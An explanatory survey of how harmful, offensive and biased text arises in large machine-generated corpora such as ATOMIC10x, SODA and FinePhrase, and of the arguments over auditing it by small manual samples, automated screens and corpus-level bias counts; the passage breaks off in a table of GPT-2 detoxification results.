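# Harmful, biased and offensive content in text generated in bulk by language models, and how it is audited

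## How text is generated in bulk, and where harmful content comes from

Researchers and companies use language models to write encyclopaedia entries, dialogues and school exercises, and to rewrite web pages, by the million and lately by the billion. They publish the resulting collections or train other models on them. Some of the text may be harmful, offensive or biased. Auditing means finding out how much of it is, usually when people have read only a small fraction of the collection.

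### From probabilities to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number set by whoever runs the model. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then scores the tokens for the next position, and the process repeats until the text ends.

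*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service assistant is replying to a message about a refund and has only four possible continuations, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of each continuation depends heavily on the temperature.

| Continuation | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1.0 | At temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
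| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. Lowering the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 makes a denial about a hundred times rarer but not impossible, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. At 0.5, the probability of a denial is about eight in 10,000, so a million draws would produce about 800 denials.

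Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but it produces poor prose. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. A search for the most probable continuation repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. They attributed the gibberish to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together probable enough that a long text will include some of them.

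Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those that remain. The set is smaller when the model is more certain. In examples from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it may hold a single token after "2 + 2 =" and more than fifty after "I enjoy eating". The guide gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. In the refund case, with p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the first three continuations add up to 0.981, so the denial is excluded.

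Nucleus sampling is at best a partial way to get rid of bad text. It cuts improbable tokens, but a condescending sentence about immigrants can consist of ordinary words, each quite likely to follow the one before.

The random draws also explain why one prompt yields many texts. Each drawn token becomes part of the context for every later one, so two runs that differ in an early word may have little in common a few sentences later. Someone who fixes the random seed and every detail of the computation can reproduce a text exactly. This is hard on a commercial service because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, other requests processed in the same batch can shift the probabilities slightly.

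### What people generate, and how much

The largest use of text generated in bulk is as training data. Developers have collected most of the web text that crawlers can reach, and some site owners now block crawlers, so developers have models rewrite existing pages into cleaner or more instructive forms. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, an openly published corpus in which a small model rewrote web pages as tutorials, tables, mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers. It holds 1.35 billion texts and 486 billion tokens, or about 360 tokens a text. Companies generate even more text for their own models. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion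 of them rephrased web text.

Other corpora start from sources narrower than the web. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 (2023) mostly on machine-written textbooks, and an open project, Cosmopedia, later reproduced the method. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a successor, SYNTH, which contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning in eight languages, generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *DialogueForge* (2025) lists UltraChat, a collection of 1.5 million synthetic dialogues, among the field's standard resources.

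Language models can also generate knowledge bases, which consist of short statements, called triples, that link a subject to a value through a relation, such as a statue to its designer. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write down what it could about one engineer, Vannevar Bush, then about every person and thing named in the answer, and so on for ten rounds. The process took 18 days, cost $14,136, and produced 100 million triples on 6.1 million entities. A successor, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), is smaller, at 38.4 million triples, but was built with more care to distinguish entities that share a name.

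At these prices, generating text costs far less than having people read it. If a person needed ten seconds to skim each text in FinePhrase, the job would take nearly 1,900 working years. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluations of generated data measure whether a model trained on it scores better on some task, and that methods for assessing the data itself remain underdeveloped. When people do examine the texts, they often check for something other than harm. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 outputs from each of two models for completeness, length and repetition, and Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples by hand for factual accuracy.

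### Why some of the text is harmful

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. This text includes insults, slurs, bad advice and stereotypes. Training corrects the model when it assigns such language a low probability in contexts where it tends to appear, so the model learns to produce it in the same way as any other text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, which gives an instruction-tuned model. This second stage makes abusive text less likely in most settings, but the model has already learned the patterns in pretraining.

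*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this concern. GPT-3, then among the largest models, was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, and Bender and colleagues argued that no one really knew what such collections contained and that their size did not make them diverse. Internet users skew young and towards rich countries, and crawling and filtering narrow the range further, so racist and misogynistic views are overrepresented in English text relative to the population. Models trained on this text pick up both subtle bias and open abuse. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for having gathered more data than one can describe, and recommended building datasets only as large as their makers can document. FinePhrase alone is more than three times the size of GPT-3's training set, assuming roughly four bytes of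 English per token.

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, endorsed much of the Stochastic Parrots paper but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. His *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argues that the paper's argument doesn't depend on size, since a small model trained on bad text will be just as racist or sexist, and that calling models "too big" encourages people to think small ones are safe. He also doubted that a model should be ignorant of slurs, because one that had never seen them could not recognise abuse, and because literature is full of them.

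The first of these points still holds for bulk generation, where small models are now the economical choice. Niklaus and colleagues found almost no benefit from using generators with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They built FinePhrase with a model that has 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

When a model rewrites existing documents, harmful content can also come from those documents. The FinePhrase pipeline did not filter by topic, and its makers say the mix of content remains that of the web collection it started from. A faithful rewrite of a hateful page may well be hateful, even if the model would not have written such text unaided. SYNTH starts from Wikipedia articles instead, and an automated annotator gave it top marks for safety, the same as Wikipedia text. This is some evidence that the choice of source matters, although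 a dataset with a high average score can still contain some harmful texts.

### Harmful, offensive and biased text

People use these words loosely, and *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), warns that the usual categories overlap. Keeping them apart helps in auditing because they require different evidence.

Harmful text, in the narrow sense, is text that can lead to damage if someone acts on it or uses it, even if its tone is friendly. A mild example is a generated cooking guide that tells readers to leave cooked rice on the counter overnight.

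Offensive text, which researchers also call toxic, is rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit. A generated product review that calls other customers idiots would count. Sarcasm might count too, even with no rude words in it, which is one reason toxicity classifiers (programs that score text for offensiveness) make mistakes.

Bias is a systematic difference in how groups of people are portrayed or how often they appear. There is nothing wrong with one generated story about a nurse named Anna, but if nearly all the nurses in 10,000 stories are women, the stories together show a pattern that cannot be seen in any one of them.

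Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found a gender skew of this kind in GPTKB v1.5. Entries that state a gender include 39.5 women for every man among nurses and 0.38 among software engineers. The ratio across all such entries is 1.16, close to even. How far the figure for nurses is a distortion depends on what it is compared with, since most real nurses are women too. Someone reading the entries one at a time would have no reason to ask whether the figures are distorted.

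A reader can usually judge whether a text is harmful or offensive by reading it, though readers may disagree about the context. A single text sometimes shows bias too, as when it states a stereotype outright, but often bias can only be found by counting what appears across many texts.

### Auditing a corpus, auditing a generator

Ghosh and colleagues could make that count because a finished corpus such as GPTKB v1.5 is a fixed collection, so an auditor can check every item by computer. They also searched all of its relations for sensitive personal details. Among the entries for people, they found two with a phone number, one with an email address and none with a postal address. Such a search finds only the patterns it looks for, so it would miss a phone number filed under an unexpected relation. Free prose is also harder to search than labelled triples. But because the corpus doesn't change,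 later auditors can try a better search on the same items.

A generator is a language model together with the prompts and sampling settings used to produce text from it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense with negligible probability, but the rest are still too many to list, so an auditor can only draw samples and infer from them what the other outputs are like. The result applies only to that generator, because a new prompt, a higher temperature or an updated model creates a different one with its own probabilities.

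The two tasks are easy to confuse because every generated corpus is a sample from a generator. Removing every offensive text from a published corpus makes that corpus safe to share, but it doesn't change the generator, which will keep producing offensive texts at the same rate.

The harm rate is the share of texts that meet a stated definition of harmful, which may include offensive text. Multiplying this rate by the number of texts gives the expected number of harmful texts. At a rate of one in 10,000, a corpus of a million texts would contain 100 harmful texts on average over many runs of the same generator. If the texts were independent, about 95 per cent of runs would produce between 80 and 120. Texts that share a prompt or a source document tend to be harmful or harmless together, which widens this range without changing the average.

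The table applies two rates to corpora of different sizes. The rates are purely illustrative and do not describe the named corpora.

| Corpus | Number of texts | Expected harmful texts at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corpus of one million | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| UltraChat | 1.5 million dialogues | 150 | 1.5 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | 6.1 million entries | 610 | 6.1 |
| FinePhrase | 1.35 billion | 135,000 | 1,350 |

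If one text in 10,000 is harmful, a reader who opens one at random will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a publisher that releases a million will have published about a hundred harmful texts. How much that matters depends on what they contain. A hundred rude reviews are a smaller problem than a hundred pieces of dangerous medical advice.

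## The case for narrow prompts and a small manual check, and three objections to it

Papers that present a generated corpus often end with a short ethics statement. Some of these statements make the same defence, that the prompts kept the model to a harmless topic and that people who read a small sample found almost nothing bad. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), which used GPT-3 to write a corpus of everyday common sense called ATOMIC10x, makes this defence most clearly. Its argument depends on what the generated texts look like.

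### How GPT-3 wrote ATOMIC10x

ATOMIC, the resource they started from, is a collection of things most people take for granted about everyday events, written by crowd workers. Each entry is a triple of an event, a relation and an inference. For example, the event "X attacks Y", where X and Y are unnamed people, could be hindered if X is restrained. The newest human-written version had 23 relations. West and colleagues took the seven that deal with causes and effects, generated many more entries for them, and used those entries to train a smaller model.

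The researchers generated the events first. They picked 100 typical items, such as "X looks at flowers", from the human-written corpus, avoiding any that had errors of grammar or logic or overlapped in meaning. For each prompt, a program drew ten of the 100 at random, wrote them out as a numbered list, and left number 11 for the model to fill in. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten events from 100, so hardly any two prompts contained the same ten. The largest GPT-3 model, using nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 and a penalty on repetition, produced 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written corpus.

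The researchers next generated inferences for every event and every relation. Each prompt gave the model ten worked examples, then a new event with the same opening words for the model to complete. For the relation about what an event requires, one example states that for X to go jogging, X needed to wear running shoes. The researchers found that results improved when they replaced X with an ordinary name, so they did this during generation and put X back afterwards.

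Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, wrote ten inferences for each combination, because the largest model would have cost too much. This produced 11.55 million inferences (165,000 × 7 × 10). After the researchers removed duplicates and fragments of fewer than three characters, 6,456,300 triples remained.

| What the relation covers | Example from ATOMIC10x | Triples | Average length of inference, in words |
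|---|---|---|---|
| What X does as a result | X starts running, so X gets in shape | 1,054,391 | 4.7 |
| How X feels | X is not well liked, so X feels lonely | 1,033,123 | 1.8 |
| What would hinder the event | X sings a song, but not if X can't remember the lyrics | 1,028,092 | 7.5 |
| Why X does it | X takes up new employment to be self-sufficient | 965,921 | 5.9 |
| How others see X | X takes care of a monkey, so X is seen as kind | 884,318 | 2.7 |
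| What X needed beforehand | X learns to type fast, having taken typing lessons | 760,232 | 6.0 |
| What X wants next | X and Y argue, so X wants to avoid Y | 730,223 | 5.2 |

Both GPT-3 models were pretrained without instruction tuning, so a tendency to refuse does not explain the lack of harmful text in ATOMIC10x.

The researchers did add a filter, which they call a critic. They collected 10,000 human judgements of whether a triple was correct and trained a classifier to predict them. At its strictest setting, the critic cut the corpus from about 6.5 million triples to 2.5 million and raised the share that human raters accepted from 78.5 to 96.4 per cent. It discarded, for example, a triple in which X cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. But the human labels recorded correctness, and an offensive triple can be plausible, so there is no reason to expect the critic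 to remove it.

### The argument in the ethics section

The ethics section of the paper is short, and its main argument can stand as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Text that pretrained models write without constraints can often be harmful, biased or offensive. West and colleagues accept this, and cite the Stochastic Parrots paper.
2. The texts in ATOMIC10x are narrow. They describe simple, generic situations with anonymous people in them, and deal only with causes and effects.
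3. Careful prompting kept the model on these topics.
4. A manual inspection of 100 generated examples turned up nothing significantly harmful, except for one example with adult content.
5. So "the potential for harmful generation is very low".

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the generations are narrow and constrained. The researchers give this as the main reason the risk is small, and they use the 100 examples to confirm that it is. Showing that 100 examples prove very little would therefore weaken the argument without refuting it, since the narrowness of the texts might be reason enough to expect few harmful ones.

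The argument also relies on the unstated premise that text on these topics is harmless. "Everyday situations" include people attacking each other, stealing and having sex, and a good corpus about causes and effects in daily life will cover some of this. In one published example, X steals his grandfather's sword. The researchers chose their 100 seed events for grammar, logic and variety, and mention no check that the events were inoffensive. They describe the prompting as quite effective at keeping the model on topic, but don't report how often it strayed. Even if it never strayed, an unknown share of the text could still be unpleasant.

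The researchers give few details about the inspection, though their wording suggests that they did the reading themselves. They do not say how they picked the 100 examples, whether these came from the full corpus or a filtered version, or what they counted as significant harm. It is also unclear whether they found zero significantly harmful examples or one, because the example with adult content could be an exception to "none significantly harmful" or just something they thought worth mentioning. The difference is considerable at this scale, since one in 100 would mean about 65,000 triples if the rest of the corpus were like the sample.

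In a second passage, the researchers discuss misuse, such as surveillance or the production of fake news. They again argue that the data is generic, and they think it is too simple to be much help to anyone building a harmful system. This claim is about how people could use the corpus, and it could be true even if the corpus contained a lot of offensive text.

### What speaks for the defence

The defence is stronger than the brief ethics section suggests, because anonymity does protect people. A triple about X cannot defame a real person or reveal a private address, unlike an entry in a knowledge base about named people. Anonymity also weakens the link to social groups, although pronouns remain, as when the sword belongs to *his* grandfather.

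The texts are also very short. An event has about five words and an inference between two and eight, whereas the average text in the FinePhrase corpus has about 360 tokens. Nobody can fit working instructions for a weapon or persuasive false medical advice into so few words. Brevity does less to prevent offence, because a single word can be an insult.

ATOMIC10x is also more repetitive than its size suggests. The million or so triples about how X feels use only about 2,000 distinct inferences, and those about how others see X use about 8,000. One person could read all 10,000 in two working days, at five seconds each. This would miss inferences that are offensive only when paired with a particular event, such as an ordinary adjective that the event makes cruel. It would still check nearly a third of the corpus far more thoroughly than reading 100 triples. West and colleagues don't report trying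 this, but being able to do it counts in favour of narrow generation.

The model also had no users who might try to make it misbehave, as people do with public chatbots. Much of the research on harmful output deals with such attempts. Here the researchers wrote everything in the prompts except the generated event at the end of each inference prompt. That exception matters somewhat, because an unpleasant event from the first stage went into seven prompts at the second and could end up in as many as 70 triples.

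Finally, having people read all the text would cost far more than generating it. West and colleagues estimate that ATOMIC10x cost about $6,000 to generate, compared with about $40,000 for the human-written corpus, which is less than a tenth as large. They paid raters at least $15 an hour. At that wage, and at five seconds a triple, reading all of ATOMIC10x once would take about 9,000 hours and cost about $135,000, more than twenty times as much as generating it. Requiring a full human reading would in effect force researchers to give up the method.

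Cost explains why nobody read all six million triples, but not why only 100 were read for harm. The same researchers paid people to judge 10,000 triples for the critic and another 3,000 to measure quality. Adding a question to the form about whether each triple was offensive would have produced a sample 130 times as large for little extra money.

### The same check since 2021

Later researchers have kept the method, with variations. *MIND* (2024) describes a collection of shopping intentions, or reasons someone might buy a product, generated with models that handle both images and text. Four graduate students reviewed 200 sampled items and reported no harmful content.

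*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a more ambitious project, extended the original ATOMIC by moving between the general and the particular. ChatGPT might turn "enjoys exercising in the gym" into "healthy lifestyle", and the open model Llama 2 would then turn that into a new case, "go on a balanced diet". The process produced 6.18 million generalisations and the same number of new cases, in total about twice as many items as in ATOMIC10x. Four students specialising in machine common sense checked for harm. Wang and colleagues describe this as a thorough assessment of a random sample that found no significant harm, but they don't give the size of the sample. For plausibility, they report that four annotators judged 3,000 triples of each kind and accepted 82.6 per cent of the generalisations and 77.9 per cent of the new cases before filtering. Without a sample size, readers can't work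 out how far to trust the finding on harm, as they can with the plausibility figures.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) built a much smaller dataset, of 1,957 tables, to test how well models can compile tables for literature reviews. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the table captions as user requests and to write questions about the contents. They instructed it to avoid privacy violations, violence, racial discrimination, hate speech, and sexual or self-harm content, so the output was restricted by explicit instruction as well as by topic. They then inspected 100 random entries, found nothing offensive, and concluded that the dataset was safe and would have no harmful impact. This conclusion is stronger than the 2021 claim of "very low" risk, but rests on a sample of the same size. It is also easier to believe, because the subject is dry and academic and the model was trained to refuse harmful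 requests.

Some papers report no manual check and argue only from the topic of the text. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a test of how well models follow the changing aims of online shoppers, has a paragraph headed "Offensive Content Inspection" that mentions no inspection. It argues that offensive content is unlikely because the generated text is grounded in product information and constrained by the shopping session, and because nobody asked the models for harmful content.

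*It's All Training* makes a similar argument about SYNTH, a corpus of 77.9 million texts generated from Wikipedia articles. It calls the risk of misuse limited because the released models are small and the corpus is grounded in encyclopaedic sources. But the pipeline also includes creative writing, for which the prompts specified features such as poetic form, style and persona independently of the source articles. Grounding in an encyclopaedia does not show that those texts are harmless. The paper reports automated safety scores but no human reading for harm.

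| Corpus | Texts that people read for harm | Who read them | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC10x (2021) | 100 | Apparently the researchers | One with adult content, nothing else significantly harmful |
| *MIND* (2024) | 200 | Four graduate students | No harmful content |
| CANDLE (2024) | A random sample of unstated size | Four students | No significant harm |
| Literature-review tables (2025) | 100 | Apparently the researchers | No offensive content |
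| *SessionIntentBench* (2025) | None mentioned | – | – |
| SYNTH (2026) | None reported | – | High marks from an automated annotator |

These cases show that the practice has lasted, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. The four papers from 2024 and 2025 all acknowledge the same two Hong Kong research grants, and Weiqi Wang is the first author of two of the papers. They may reflect the habits of one group of researchers more than those of the field.

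### Objection: a machine should screen every text

Someone who reads 100 triples of ATOMIC10x leaves more than 99.99 per cent of it unread. The check also removes almost nothing. If the researchers deleted the triple with adult content, any others like it remained in the unread part. A program can score every text and list those to delete, and people who hold this view see no excuse for doing less now that such programs are cheap.

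Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this approach into CuratorKIT, an open-source tool for preparing training data. A classifier scores each text for six kinds of toxicity. In their example settings, a text passes if its highest score is below 0.1 and fails if it is above 0.5. A language model checks only the texts in between, which keeps the cost down. The tool keeps every rejected text with the reason for its rejection, and the developers treat any text lost without a record as a bug. Outsiders can therefore examine the decisions, which they can't do if they are told only that 100 examples looked fine.

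CuratorKIT applies this screen to source documents, before a model writes anything. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on generated text. The researchers' prompts forbade offensive, sexual and political content, much as the prompts for the literature-review tables did. The researchers also had a second language model audit the results and remove violations.

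People who use classifiers know that they make mistakes. They argue that researchers can rerun a flawed screen with a better classifier, whereas texts left unread in a manual check are not checked at all.

### Objection: small samples give false security

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, object to judging a model by one or a few outputs per prompt. Such tests, they write, "may provide a false sense of security". A prompt's harmful outputs may be so rare that they appear only after thousands of attempts, and some of the requests they tested took 10,000 or more. Rare outputs can still occur regularly when a model is used at large scale. If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that handles a million queries a day will give one harmful answer a day on average.

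The researchers built ATOMIC10x by running about 1.16 million different inference prompts, one for each pairing of 165,000 events with seven relations. A sample of 100 triples can cover at most 100 of those prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so good results from a few prompts are a weak guide to the rest. If one triple in 10,000 were vile, the corpus would contain about 650 of them, and a person who read 100 triples would most likely see none.

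On this view, a small clean sample can be worse than no sample. Researchers who have read 100 texts and found them harmless may feel entitled to call the dataset safe, as Wang and colleagues did with their literature-review tables, and have little reason to look further. Had they read nothing, they would at least know that they don't know what is in their corpus. Such a check is most likely to miss rare texts, which may be the ones a publisher cares about most.

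### Objection: bias belongs to the whole corpus

*Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines harm across a whole set of statements. It studies two older collections of common-sense statements, ConceptNet and GenericsKB, which people had written or which came from web pages. It defines two kinds of harm in how such a collection represents groups. Overgeneralisation is the share of statements about a group that attribute something good or bad to its members as a whole. Disparity is the difference between groups, either in that share or in the number of statements about each.

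A careful reader looking for offensive text would catch "lawyers are dishonest" but would probably pass "British people are brilliant", which Mehrabi and colleagues also count as biased because it shows favouritism. Someone reading statements one at a time cannot notice that a collection contains far more statements about the British than about Persians. A somewhat larger sample would not help, because 100 triples spread over hundreds of groups leave most groups with none. A program that checks each text separately for toxicity would not help either.

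Such patterns are particularly bad in a commonsense collection, because people and models use its contents as facts about the world. Removing names may not solve the problem. GPT-3 generated the inferences for ATOMIC10x from prompts that contained ordinary names, and the researchers removed the names later. If the model wrote different things about women and men, those differences may still be in the corpus, but an auditor can no longer use the names to find them.

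### Where the four views part

A reader could accept one of the three objections and reject the other two, because they don't form a single alternative position. A good enough toxicity screen would largely answer the worry about rare outputs in a finished corpus, because it would have checked every text, but it would do nothing about the next million texts from the same generator. If the objection about bias is right, it applies to the screen too, which is the same kind of check as the 100-text one on a larger scale. Which objections to accept depends largely on facts.

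The strength of this defence depends largely on how often a model writes harmful text when nobody has asked for any. If that happens once in 100 million outputs, the defence is right and the size of the sample hardly matters. If it happens once in a thousand, narrow prompts have not done what West and colleagues needed. The results of Angell and colleagues don't show which rate is closer to the truth, because the requests behind their figure of 10,000 attempts were themselves harmful, such as one for help with a fraudulent email. The evidence has to come from innocuous prompts, and it has to distinguish between pretrained models like the GPT-3 of 2021 and the instruction-tuned models that most researchers have used since, because reassuring results for the second kind may not apply to the first.

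How much 100 harmless examples can rule out is partly arithmetic, and the two sides should be able to agree on that part. They may still disagree about what rate of harmful texts is tolerable. That rate could reasonably differ between two thousand tables about computer science and 77.9 million texts meant for training. It also depends on how harmful the rare texts are. Missing texts like the one with adult content does little harm, but missing a few hundred that encourage self-harm would be more serious.

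The case for machine screening depends on how often a classifier misses harmful texts and how often it flags harmless ones. A classifier that misses half of the harmful texts leaves a corpus that looks cleaner than it is. One that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would remove about 65,000 triples from ATOMIC10x, and might disproportionately remove those that mention certain groups if it tends to react to any mention of them. Five-word fragments without context could be hard for both machines and people to judge.

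It is not yet known whether a generated corpus still treats groups unequally when every text in it is acceptable, or by how much. Mehrabi and colleagues studied text that people wrote. A language model might reproduce the patterns in that text, exaggerate them or, after instruction tuning, write about groups more evenly than people do. Counting would show which of these happens, if the texts still mention the groups.

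All four views also make assumptions about the effects of harmful or skewed text. The three objections matter most if a small amount of it affects the models trained on it or the people who read it. West and colleagues thought their data was too simple to be useful to harmful systems, but they did train a model on it. An experiment can measure what such a model learns from a few bad examples among millions.

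## Whether narrow, harmless prompts keep harmful text out

A prompt changes the probability of every token that follows it, and so of every subject the text might turn to. After ten examples of everyday events, an eleventh everyday event is very likely and a political rant very unlikely. But the rant is still possible, and the eleventh event could itself be unpleasant.

### Drift, and harm within the topic

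The harm rate of a generator is a sum over topics:

harm rate = Σ_t P(t) × h(t)

Here P(t) is the probability that a text is about topic t, and h(t) is the share of texts on that topic that are harmful. Prompts that restrict the topic mainly change P(t). The model can still produce harmful text, either by drifting to another topic with a high harm rate or by writing harmful texts on the intended topic.

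The table splits a corpus about everyday life into three parts. All its numbers are invented.

| Topic | Share of texts | Harm rate within the topic | Harmful texts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful everyday events | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 |
| Theft, assault and other hostile events | 4.9% | 1 in 500 | 98 |
| Anything off topic | 0.1% | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| All texts | 100% | about 1 in 7,800 | 127.5 |

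In this example, a prompt that stopped all drift would cut the harm rate by only about a sixth, because most of the harm comes from hostile events.

The prompts that West and colleagues published for ATOMIC10x include hostile events as examples, so a model that follows them will sometimes write about violence. One list of ten sample events includes "X unloads an atomic bomb" and "X breaks X's back". The prompt about how others see a person opens with Devin, who bullies Jean and is seen as dominant. In the prompt about intentions, Sydney destroys Ryan to punish him.

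Text can describe violence without being harmful. West and colleagues told their crowd workers that it is acceptable to say that criminals commit crimes, because that is what the word means, but prejudiced to say that homeless people are lazy. Both statements would be on topic in a corpus about how people see each other, so a prompt that only sets the topic cannot keep the first and exclude the second.

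The same form had a box for workers to tick if they found a triple inappropriate, prejudiced or offensive. The researchers used this set-up for all their human evaluations, including the one for their correctness filter. This gave them a way to collect thousands of judgements about offence, but their ethics section cites only the 100 examples.

### What ATOMIC10x events turned into

In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) built a corpus of 1.5 million conversations from ATOMIC10x. They had GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned model, expand each triple into a story of two or three sentences and then write a conversation to fit it. Their filtering figures give some idea of how much the text drifted off topic and how much harmful text appeared within the topic.

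The conversations drifted only modestly from their prompts. Of those that had passed the earlier filters, GPT-3.5 itself classified 95 per cent as containing the intended event. Human raters found the whole triple, both event and inference, in 88 of the 100 cases they checked. These figures put a rough limit on drift but don't measure any harm from it, because a conversation can lose its event without becoming unpleasant.

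Kim and colleagues also ran two safety filters. One discarded 4.3 per cent of the conversations because someone in them seemed to need help, usually in a crime or an emergency. The other discarded about 1 per cent for violence, hate or sexual content. The first figure mostly reflects how often danger comes up in everyday life, since a conversation about calling an ambulance does a reader no harm. The second is closer to a harm rate, although such filters miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. In a corpus of this size, 1 per cent is more than 10,000 conversations.

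The SODA result weakens the argument that simple, generic situations lead to harmless text. The situations came from ATOMIC10x and the model had been trained to follow instructions, yet the filters still removed thousands of conversations. The result does not show that 1 per cent of ATOMIC10x is offensive, because a typical SODA conversation has nearly eight turns of about 16 words, which leaves far more room for offensive content than a triple does.

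### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the evidence that innocuous prompts can lead to offensive text goes back to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, scored the results from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

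The researchers tested five models, all pretrained without instruction tuning: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and CTRL in two modes. CTRL takes a label at the start of its prompt that specifies what kind of text to write. One mode used a label for general web text and the other a label for Wikipedia. Each continuation had at most 20 tokens.

Their main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the average score of the worst text in a batch:

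expected maximum toxicity = average of max(s_1, …, s_k)

The scores s_1 to s_k belong to k texts from the same prompt, and the average runs over all prompts. The measure rises with k because a larger batch is more likely to include a very toxic text. It describes how toxic the worst text is likely to be, but not how many texts are toxic, so the researchers also reported how often at least one text in a batch of 25 was toxic.

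The researchers first let five models write with no prompt beyond a marker for the start of a text. They generated 10,000 texts per model, repeatedly drew batches from this pool, and averaged the worst toxicity score from each batch. This average passed 0.5 for all five models within 100 texts, and 0.9 for most of them within 1,000. For GPT-2, it was 0.65 at 100 texts.

When GPT-2 generated 25 texts without a prompt, at least one was toxic 33 per cent of the time. This implies that about 1.6 per cent of individual texts were toxic, since 0.984 to the power of 25 is about 0.67.

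The researchers then used the half-sentences as prompts. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries for half of the non-toxic prompts, compared with 60% for GPT-1, 47% for GPT-2 and 49% for CTRL in its web mode. For toxic prompts, the share was between 81% and 90% for all five models.

GPT-3's figure of one half implies that at least about 2.7 per cent of its texts after non-toxic prompts were toxic. The average would be 2.7 per cent if every prompt carried the same risk, but it is higher because some prompts are much riskier than others, and a second or third toxic text from the same prompt adds nothing to the count. The same reasoning gives at least 2.5 per cent for GPT-2. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication, found that 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5, and that toxic text appeared even after non-toxic prompts.

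CTRL's Wikipedia mode is the closest of these tests to a topic-constraining prompt. With no other prompt, it produced clearly less toxic text than the other models. Once it had half a web sentence to continue, that advantage nearly disappeared, and it produced a toxic text for 44 per cent of non-toxic prompts. The half-sentence, which was closer and more specific, largely overrode the Wikipedia label. In ATOMIC10x, the researchers wrote or chose nearly everything in the prompt, so there was less to override their examples. In a pipeline that inserts web pages or other outside text into a fixed prompt, that text is more likely to override the prompt.

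### How innocuous the prompts were

These figures overstate the risk from ordinary prompts because Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences. Such sentences are rare on the web, so the researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Half of the 100,000 sentences therefore scored at least 0.5, but only 21,888 of the first halves, which were used as prompts, did. So at least 28,112 of the 78,112 non-toxic prompts, more than a third, were the openings of toxic sentences.

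A prompt may contain no offensive words and still lead to offensive text. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts after which all five models produced at least one text scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". A list of everyday events ending in a blank line is a different kind of prompt, and the study does not show that GPT-3 would have a 50% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 tries after such a list.

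### Attempts to clean up GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. The table gives the probability of at least one toxic text in a batch.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Blocking a list of offensive words | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
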